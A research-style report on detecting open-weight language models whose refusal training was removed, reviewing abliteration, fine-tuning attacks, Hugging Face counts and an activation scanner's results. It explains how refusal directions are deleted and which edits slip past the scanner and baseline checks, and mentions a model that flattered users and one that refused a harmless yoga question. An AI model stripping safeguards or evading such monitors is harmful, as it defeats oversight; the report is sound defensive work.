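# Can Internal Activation Telemetry Detect Tampered Open-Weight Models After Deployment?

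## Tampered open-weight models and who can look inside them

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. But the refusal behavior is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and many hobbyists and a few companies edit those parameters to remove it. Some then publish the edited model, while others run it as a service.

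The obvious way to detect a tampered model is to send it harmful requests and read its replies. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) lists three drawbacks: this takes many queries, it cannot cover every kind of harm, and an attacker can train a model to refuse well-known test prompts while answering other harmful requests. An inspector can instead use telemetry, meaning measurements recorded inside the model while it runs, and compare it with the same measurements from the trusted original (the reference model).

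Detecting tampered models with activation telemetry involves three questions: whether anybody changed the model, whether the change removed its safety behaviour, and whether anyone who would act on the answer can measure the activations. Answering one does little to answer the others.

### Weights, activations and the ordinary ways of changing a model

A model's weights are billions of numbers arranged in matrices, and a saved set of them is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about 16 gigabytes. Software processes a prompt by splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turning each token into a list of numbers, and passing those lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own matrices. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay fixed between prompts, but the activations are computed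 anew for each one, so they aren't in the checkpoint file and can only be recorded by running the model on some input.

Pretraining on internet text gives a model its knowledge but doesn't make it reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model on people's judgements of sample answers, then use its scores to train the first model. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the original model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In a model that refuses, the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, along a particular direction. Researchers call this the refusal direction, and much of the hope for internal detectors depends on it.

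A derivative is a checkpoint made by changing another one, and there are many innocent reasons to make one. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, such as medical questions or a company's support tickets. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to add to them. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which loses some accuracy but lets a large model fit on a home computer. Model merging blends the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them matrix by matrix. A detector that only checks whether a file differs from the original would flag all of these.

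In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token, which saves computation. Mistral's Mixtral, for instance, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. The routing pattern, meaning which experts processed which tokens, is also worth recording because an edit that changes how a model handles harmful requests might change it too.

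### Taking the refusals out

A safety-stripped model is a derivative whose trained refusals someone has removed or greatly weakened. Making one can take little money or time. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) cites one team that used LoRA to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. He also cites another that used 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected. Abliteration requires no training, because the editor finds the refusal direction and alters the weights directly to suppress it.

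Until late 2025, abliteration required a working knowledge of model internals and some Python. Then Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, which does it with a single terminal command. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) tracked stripped models on Hugging Face, the largest hub for downloading checkpoints, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new stripped originals. The monthly average rose from about 89 originals before the tool's release to about 338 after it.

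Developers have tried to train models that resist tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences built in. They ran nine attacks, searched over 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives higher scores to answers that comply and are specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

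The cap on lost ability is important to that design because some attacks produce a model that scores as harmful but is too damaged to give much practical help. Even with the cap, attacks can remove the protection that refusal training gives models of this size while preserving most of their capability.

In their benchmark, Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals. A detector that picks up the loss of refusals therefore cannot tell, on that evidence alone, whether the tampering was malicious. One of the benchmark's nine attacks perturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so a scan of the weight file would not detect it.

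Detecting tampering matters more when the model is more capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has strong abilities for building complete cyber exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Weak safeguards also limit detection, because a detector that looks for missing refusals has less to find when refusals were already weak in the official release.

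### How many there are

Sokhansanj counted 8,608 modified repositories (project pages with files, usually for one model) on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025. The count is based on words in names, tags and descriptions, so it measures how models are labelled. The search terms include "uncensored" and "unfilter", but also "roleplay", which surely brings in some models whose makers wanted better fiction and left refusals unchanged.

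The behavioural evidence comes from a much smaller sample. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified originals on 50 unsafe prompts, counting both partial and full compliance. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average and the originals 19.2%. An earlier preprint of the study gives 74.1% and 18.8%. Later writers, including Messenger, quote "74–80%", which combines the averages from the two versions and is not a range across models. The standard deviation among the modified models is 11.4 percentage points. The baseline is also limited because it includes only five originals, one of which, a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into a Qwen base, complied with 39% of the prompts.

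The newer count from 10a Labs is larger and somewhat cleaner. The company searched in English, Chinese and Japanese, crawled everything that 15 known producers had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false hits, leaving 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 merges and 178 data sets for removing refusals. No human checked the sorting, and the search covered only public repositories.

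*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, within days of the end of the 10a Labs count. Stripped models and their copies make up a little under half a percent of that total, but people do use them. Sokhansanj tallied 43.1 million downloads for the 2025 set, slightly more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model, at the time.

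Two-thirds of the 10a Labs repositories are compressed copies. The typical stripped checkpoint on the hub has been quantized and repackaged for home computers by someone other than the person who removed the refusals. This matters for anyone building a detector because nearly all the checkpoint's weights will differ slightly from the reference model's for reasons unrelated to safety. Sometimes the reference model is unknown. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 6.3% of the entries, mostly repackaged models with custom names and no record of the model they were made from.

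All these figures leave out most stripped models that carry no telltale words. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) call finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them. They used a graph-based classifier trained on a small set of known examples and, according to 10a Labs, identified about 11,000. That is the same order of magnitude as the keyword counts, which is mildly reassuring about the counts of labelled models but is little evidence about models whose makers are trying to avoid detection.

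### Four ways a stripped model reaches somebody

The counts cover **openly labelled** models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. One uploader advertises an abliterated GLM-5.3 that, in the uploader's own tests, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. An internal detector adds little here because the uploader has already disclosed the edit. It might check whether the edit worked, since some "uncensored" models still refuse a fair number of requests. The remaining question is whether to host the model, which Hugging Face's rules do not clearly settle.

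**Mislabelled as the original.** A repository carries the name or description of an ordinary model or a harmless fine-tune, but the model inside no longer refuses harmful requests. A detector is useful here, but it can mistake weak safety behaviour for tampering. Messenger includes Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 among the mislabelled models, and it complied with 95% of 20 harmful prompts, but it is Mistral's own official release and nobody tampered with it. A scanner that flags it has correctly reported weak safety behaviour but found no evidence of a change. Conversely, a quantized copy of a well-behaved model has altered weights but still refuses harmful requests.

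**Substituted in a supply chain.** The user requests the genuine model by its correct name, but an attacker who has compromised the registry or the download path supplies different weights. An insider who alters a model that an organisation already runs achieves much the same thing. An old defence that takes little compute is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if a single bit changes. If the developer publishes the official file's hash, a user who wants exactly that file can detect the swap without examining activations. But many people want a quantized or converted copy, and a legitimate copy also fails the hash comparison. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, which gives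 any actor along the way a chance to introduce something harmful. The case for internal measurements is probably strongest for copies that should behave like the original but cannot match it bit for bit.

**Served covertly behind an interface.** An operator runs a stripped model on its own machines and presents it to customers as an ordinary one. The known services are open about what they sell. A startup called Abliteration AI offers access to a GLM-5.3 it abliterated itself but does not release the weights, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company's home page lists the model as live and markets the service to security teams. Because the weights are unreleased, scans of public hubs cannot reach that checkpoint. A covert operator could use the same setup without telling customers that the model had been modified.

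Cloud hosting of uncensored models seems to be growing. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, and called such hosting rare. In 2026, 10a Labs described Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells several uncensored products by the token. 10a Labs also found 110 GitHub projects that mention Telegram, a messaging app where a bot can give nontechnical users access to an uncensored model.

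### Who can measure what

Each of these cases puts the model in front of different people, and what those people can inspect varies a great deal.

| Vantage point | Files | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Every checkpoint that users upload to it | Only if the hub runs the model itself on test prompts | Replies to its own test prompts; nothing from downloaders' use |
| Inference host (a company running models for customers) | The checkpoints it serves | Yes, on test prompts and on live traffic | Yes, within its privacy commitments |
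| Organisation running its own copy | Its own copy | Yes, on test prompts and on live traffic | Yes |
| Customer of an interface | None | None | Replies to its own prompts |
| Original developer | The original, plus whatever others publish | Only for copies it downloads and runs | Only from those copies; nothing from private ones |

The inference host has the fullest access, but in the covert case it is also the suspect. Its customer has the strongest reason to want a check but receives only text. An organisation running its own copy is better placed because it has the file and can record activations, and it presumably wants to know if the weights differ from the ones it intended to use. A hub holds the files and could run them on a fixed list of test prompts, called a probe set, but it would have to pay for the computation across millions of repositories.

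The original developer has little control over copies of an open-weight model once users have downloaded them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering, it went back to the previous version, which it could do because it ran the model itself. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI can stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it cannot recall the copies. Shipping a monitor with the weights would not help much either, since users can easily switch off any external safeguard that comes with a downloaded model.

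The table omits people who download a stripped model, or strip one themselves, and run it on their own machines. They can measure everything and have no reason to tell anyone. **A private copy sends no telemetry to anyone else**, and no improvement in detectors will change that. Even download figures give only a rough idea of private use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of the open-model ecosystem, notes that a large deployment can register as a single download if the user fetches the weights once and then works from local storage. Internal detection can protect people who want to know what they are running and help a hub or host that chooses to look, but it does nothing against someone who wants a model without refusals and has the hardware to run it.

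### Two meanings of "after deployment"

People use "after deployment" for two different activities. One is scanning a file after its release. Someone runs a published checkpoint on a probe set in a controlled setting and compares the measurements with those from a reference model. Anyone who can download the file can do this at any time, without the uploader's cooperation. Messenger describes this kind of scan as pre-deployment verification, which is right for a company about to deploy the model. For the developer who released the original months earlier, it comes long after deployment.

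The other is monitoring a running service. The operator records activations or routing patterns as real requests come in and looks for a shift. This can catch tampering that a scan of the file misses, such as a recent swap of weights on the server or a perturbation applied only at run time. But only the operator can do it, and live traffic is messier than a probe set because activations also shift when users start asking about different things.

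A clean result from a file scan applies to a service only if the server is running that file. An organisation with its own copy can check this by periodically rescanning the deployed model, which Messenger proposes as a defence against insiders. A customer using someone else's interface cannot scan the model.

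## What traces a safety-removing edit should leave

Internal detection is plausible because refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in activation space, which can be measured. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to describe the health benefits of yoga, responding that yoga could be dangerous.

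The calculation is short. Average the model's activations over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract. If μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the two averages, then

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, and r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The result, r̂, is the refusal direction. It has length 1, so it records the direction in which the two groups differ but not how far apart they are.

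A detector also needs that distance. The gap is the difference between the two averages measured along r̂. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) divides the gap in a suspect checkpoint by the gap in the trusted reference model, using the reference's refusal direction for both. The ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls toward 0 as refusal disappears. The division matters because activation scales differ between model families, so a gap of 3 could be large in one and small in another.

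### A toy case in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers and its refusal direction is (1, 0). One of its weight matrices has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so it turns an input (a, b) into the output (2a + b, 3b). The first output number is the component along the refusal direction. Deleting that component from the weights sets the first row to zeros, so the output is (0, 3b) for every input.

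| | Reference | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the matrix | (2, 1) and (0, 3) | (0, 0) and (0, 3) |
| Average output, harmful requests | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average output, harmless requests | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gap along (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The gap falls from 3 to 0, and so Hurtado's ratio is 0.

The edit leaves a second trace in the weights. The edited matrix minus the original has the rows (−2, −1) and (0, 0). Its rank, the number of independent rows, is one. The difference also has rank one for larger matrices, because deleting one direction changes each column only by a multiple of that direction.

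Ordinary retraining usually adjusts many weights in unrelated ways. If the difference between a two-by-two weight matrix before and after retraining has the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1), it has rank two, the highest possible for a matrix of that size. Matrices in real models have thousands of rows, so the difference from retraining can have a rank in the thousands, while the difference from a safety-removing edit along a single direction has rank one. A weight-based detector can therefore measure how much of the difference a single direction accounts for.

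If a real stripped checkpoint is also quantized, rounding errors raise the rank of its difference from the reference above one, but a single large component should still stand out if those errors are small. In the toy case, the two groups of requests become identical after the edit because they differed only along (1, 0). In real models they differ in many other ways, so they should remain distinguishable after the edit.

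### Refusal along several directions

Many directions can control refusal in a single model, so the single-direction account is too simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. The cones had up to five dimensions, although directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

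When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one direction from a model's activations, a perpendicular direction became weaker in later layers, because those layers mix their inputs non-linearly. They then set a stricter test: deleting one direction must leave the other equally strong in every layer they tracked. Several refusal directions passed. In a small Gemma model, suppressing more of these independent directions together reduced refusal further, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in different ways. But the search used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that other targets would reveal.

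Hurtado notes that if an edit removes refusal along several directions, a gap measured along one direction captures only part of the change. The trace in the weights should be less affected. Deleting five directions produces a difference of rank five at most, which is still very low for a matrix with thousands of rows.

The refusal direction also depends on the kind of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, tasks the model cannot perform and questions too vague to answer. In the Gemma model they mapped, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including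 harmless ones.

Removing the refusal directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. An inspector who built a probe set from such requests could easily conclude that the model's refusal behavior was intact.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

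A model's activations can also encode that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the request and open the model's turn. They found that activations for harmful requests clustered together at the end of the request whether or not the model refused, while activations at the end of the template clustered mainly by whether it refused.

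Clustering alone might show only that the model sometimes misjudges a request, so *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports a causal test. The test appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, then pushed the activations along each direction. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. The paper's summary adds that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do.

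The harmfulness signal can survive the loss of refusal, which is a problem for detectors. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models, some base (without chat training), some instruction-tuned and some abliterated. He fitted a harm direction separately for each model and measured its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUROC was 0.982, and abliterated models scored within 0.003 of their instruction-tuned counterparts. In the instruction-tuned models, the harm and refusal directions were about 73 degrees apart.

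Base models did well on this test too, so a clean separation between harmful and harmless requests is poor evidence that a model has working refusals. The result also depends on which model supplies the direction, because an inspector who fits a new direction to the suspect checkpoint will probably find a good separation whatever the editor did.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two positions most clearly in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted simple linear classifiers to eight original chat models, froze the classifiers, and applied them to 138 derivatives fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these derivatives, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

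At the last token of the request, the frozen classifiers worked as well as before in all 138 derivatives (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the derivatives with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Derivatives whose compliance had risen more kept less separation (rank correlation of −0.87).

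Even at the right position, a detector can miss this change if it uses the wrong statistic. At the template's last token, AUROC never fell below 0.981 because harmful requests still ranked above harmless ones, even though the two groups had moved closer together. A detector has to measure the distance between the groups, preferably comparing it with the distance in the reference model.

Some of the shrinkage in the gap is unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues ran the same test with a classifier for request length. At the template's last token, the classifier kept 72% of its separation where refusal had held and 58% where refusal had weakened. Fine-tuning disturbs the activations at this position in general, so a moderate shrinkage in the gap is, on its own, weak evidence of a safety-removing edit.

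Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found the same division across 15 models on requests where the models disagreed. Scores from the end of the request were largely shared between models and did little to predict which of them would refuse, while scores from the end of the template followed each model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues considered this dependence a defect because they wanted a monitor that catches harmful prompts even when the model complies. Tamper detection needs it, because a score that barely differs between a refusing model and a compliant one cannot reveal an edit.

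They also report that, in every model tested, a basic classifier using word frequencies ranked harm better on reworded prompts than the detector Zhao and colleagues had built from the end-of-request activations. Some of the harmfulness signal may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording rather than recognition of harm.

### Retraining that leaves the geometry in place

Abliteration targets the refusal direction, so it should disturb that direction. Retraining doesn't target it, and results vary. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a clear trace after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. The refusal signal weakened and its geometry shifted as attacks became more successful. Cao and colleagues got a similar result from harmless data. Their full fine-tunes of the same model kept only 23% to 26% of the original separation at the template's last token.

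Messenger, who sorts modifications into four classes by their activation patterns, found a counterexample in another derivative of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its maker had retrained it to be uncensored, and it complied with 97% of harmful requests in Messenger's test. Yet its middle-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts were still 5.45 standard deviations apart, well above his threshold of 3.5 for intact separation, and the direction between them had barely changed.

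The position of the measurement might explain some of this, though that is speculative. Messenger records activations at the final token of the prompt. If that token belongs to the request and not to the template, his measurement would mostly pick up harmfulness, which Cao and colleagues found intact in every derivative. Retraining might also have changed only how this model's later layers turn an intact signal into words, in which case no reading from the middle layers would detect the change.

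*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on detection. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain simple models can plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that only specially altered inputs trigger, that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof requires those inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. If an edit removes a model's refusals without a trigger, the model answers ordinary harmful requests, so anyone who sends it a few dozen can see the change.

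### When the decision moves into the reasoning

In an ordinary chat model, the first words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal, so the activations just before them are a sensible place to look. A reasoning model, however, writes a long chain of thought before it replies. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain.

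Answers to the same prompt varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one opening sentence could lead to consistent refusal while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost complete compliance.

Deleting the refusal direction still increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and performance on reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in a distilled reasoning model depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning.

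A gap measured before the chain of thought begins can therefore look normal even if the model then reasons its way to compliance. Hurtado calls reading activations along the chain an open problem. It is difficult partly because the suspect and reference models write different chains, so their activations come from different text. An inspector could give both models the same prewritten reasoning, but would then miss any change in the reasoning the suspect writes itself.

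### From a trace to a purpose

How much a trace can prove depends on what the inspector measured. A mismatched file hash shows that something changed but not what.

The weight difference contains more information, but its rank does not show what the edit was for. If we swap the two matrices in the toy case, so that the edit adds refusal instead of deleting it, the difference still has rank one and only the signs change. Hurtado warns that a low-rank difference can come from strengthening safety as well as from removing it. LoRA also produces low-rank differences by design. Most of the derivatives that Cao and colleagues made used rank-16 corrections, whether they were trained on general instructions, code or medical questions.

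A fall in the activation gap is better evidence that refusal has weakened, since a safety-strengthening edit should not shrink it. But it cannot distinguish malicious tampering from accidental weakening, which is easy to cause. Cao and colleagues made 21 LoRA fine-tunes of their seven main models on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless general instructions, and refusal weakened in all of them. Fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems usually had little effect, but it raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

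Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training even when the data is carefully selected. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples chosen because they conflicted least with safety training. Harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time. Distinguishing accidental from deliberate removal requires evidence from outside the model, such as training records or the uploader's description.

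## Controlled measurements of activations

Google's Activation-based Model Scanner is an open-source tool that uses the gap between harmful and harmless activations to assess a checkpoint. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built it and tested it on 14 models. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card and doesn't require the model to generate any replies.

### How the scanner scores a model

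The scanner covers three concepts: harmful content, resistance to prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions) and the ability to refuse. Each concept has 16 pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair for harmful content consists of a question about how to build an explosive device at home and another about how to build a birdhouse at home. The similar wording makes it harder for vocabulary alone to produce a high score.

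For each concept, the scanner records the activations at the last token of every prompt and calculates a direction in the same way as the refusal direction. It then measures how far along that direction each prompt lies and computes

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ_pooled

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and σ_pooled is their pooled standard deviation, usually the square root of the average of the two variances. If the harmful prompts average 9, the harmless ones average 3, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.5, the separation is 6 divided by 1.5, or 4. The scanner repeats the calculation at layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the layer with the greatest separation.

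The verdict depends on the lowest of the three concept scores. A model passes if that score is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2.0. Messenger calls this threshold check Tier 1, and it needs no reference model. Tier 2 compares the suspect model with a stored baseline, made by scanning a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. To pass, the suspect's directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the baseline's, and its separation must differ from the baseline's by less than 20%. A baseline takes up only about 50 kilobytes, so a company could easily keep one for every model it uses.

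### The fourteen models

Messenger also sent each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and sorted the replies by searching the first 250 characters for refusal phrases. The compliance rates appear to count a partial answer as half a compliant one. The separations below are for the harmful-content concept, and the intervals come from resampling its 16 pairs 1,000 times.

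| Model | Kind | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Official chat | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Official chat | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Official chat | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Official chat | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Official chat | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Official chat | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
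| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Official chat | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | Uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
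| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

The scanner works well on models that never had refusal training. The two base models and the two Dolphin models, which were trained on data with refusals filtered out, all score below 1.4 and comply with most requests. The official, untampered Mistral model scores about as low and complies about as often.

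Abliteration lowers the Llama model's score from 5.67 to 3.33, low enough for the scanner to issue a warning. The scanner chooses the best layer for each model separately, which hides part of the drop. At layer 13, where the original scores 5.67, the abliterated copy scores only 2.42. Measuring the suspect model at the reference model's best layer would probably make the scanner more sensitive, but the scanner would then need a reference model.

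Two stripped models pass outright. The abliterated Gemma scores 4.54, just below the original's 4.66, even though it complied with all 20 requests. DarkIdol, the retrained Llama whose intact geometry was hard to explain under the theory, scores higher than five of the seven official models.

Among models that pass, separation predicts behaviour poorly. Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.2-1B have nearly equal scores, but Gemma complied with 5% of requests and Llama with 57%. This difference would be expected if the scanner mostly measures whether a model detects harm, since Cao and colleagues found that a model can still detect harm after it stops refusing.

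The low base-model scores are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Llorente-Saguer's base models separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, Messenger's separations of 0.48 and 0.69 correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.63 and 0.69. His matched wording may explain some of the difference because it gives the models fewer vocabulary cues. Whatever the cause, the difference weakens his claim that safety training creates the separation, since the amount found in a base model seems to depend heavily on the test used.

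### Four classes of modification

Messenger sorts the modifications by what they do to the separation and to the direction.

Missing or removed safety training reduces the separation to below 1.5, as in the base models and the Dolphin models. The threshold check detects this without a reference.

Standard abliteration, as in the Llama copy, shrinks the separation and rotates the direction. To measure the rotation, Messenger computed the direction in the original and in the copy at every layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.45 and fell to 0.30 at layer 21. Both of the scanner's checks flag the copy.

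In the abliterated Gemma, the direction rotated but the two groups of prompts stayed far apart. The rotation was much smaller than in the Llama copy, with an average similarity of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.70. The uploader reported that the usual weight edit did not work properly on Gemma 2, which rescales each layer's output before adding it to the running activations, and so used a different method. Two checkpoints labeled "abliterated" can therefore have quite different activations. Scanning more layers doesn't help detect the copy either, because the original and the abliterated Gemma have almost the same separation at every layer. The separation drops below 3.5 at two of the 30 layers in each model, so a rule strict enough to flag the copy would also flag the original.

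DarkIdol is the only example of what Messenger calls behavioural fine-tuning, which changes the replies but leaves both the separation and the direction intact. Its separation stays between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer he measured. The scanner cannot detect this class because it measures the middle layers, and the change probably takes effect in the later ones, where the model converts its representation of the request into words.

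The maker of DarkIdol has not documented the training, so the mechanism is uncertain. Messenger suggests preference training that mainly shifts the output probabilities, fine-tuning of only the final layers, or heavy instruction training that suppresses refusal words, but he verified none of these. His table of direction similarity covers four pairs and omits DarkIdol, so readers have little evidence beyond his statement that its direction is unchanged. Detecting such a model would require examining the final layers, the probabilities of refusal words, or the replies.

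### Does the baseline comparison catch Gemma?

By Messenger's measurements, the abliterated Gemma passes the baseline comparison at the layer the scanner selects, although he counts it as caught and calls the comparison the essential check for edits of this kind. The cosine similarity is 0.83, above the stated minimum of 0.8. The separation falls from 4.70 to 4.01, a drift of about 15%, which is within the stated limit of 20%.

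He justifies this by saying that the similarity falls below 0.8 at most of the other layers. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.70, because the remaining layers would have to be almost unchanged. A rule that failed a model on its worst layer would catch this one, since the similarity drops below 0.8 in at least one layer. But that rule is stricter than the one he describes, and he does not test how many harmless derivatives it would fail.

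The tests of the comparison also don't show whether it can tell a stripped model from an ordinary fine-tune. Messenger reports four pairs: the official Llama against itself, the two abliterated models against their originals, and a Dolphin model against a chat model that is not its parent. Only the first pair, a model compared with an identical copy, should pass. The results show that the comparison can detect large changes.

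### How reliable are the scores?

Messenger set the thresholds using the same 14 models, so he also ran a leave-one-out test. He removed one model, recalculated the thresholds from the other 13, classified the removed model, and repeated this for all 14. The scanner put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category. The passing threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model he removed.

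The scanner's four errors were on Mistral, DarkIdol and the two abliterated models. It rated Mistral and the abliterated Llama as more severe than their labels, but their compliance rates of 95% and 93% suggest that the scanner was more accurate than the labels. It missed DarkIdol and the other abliterated model, so it detected three of the five deliberately stripped models. Five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Hurtado later tested the scanner on more public checkpoints and found held-out detection rates of only 35% for the threshold check and 42% for the baseline comparison.

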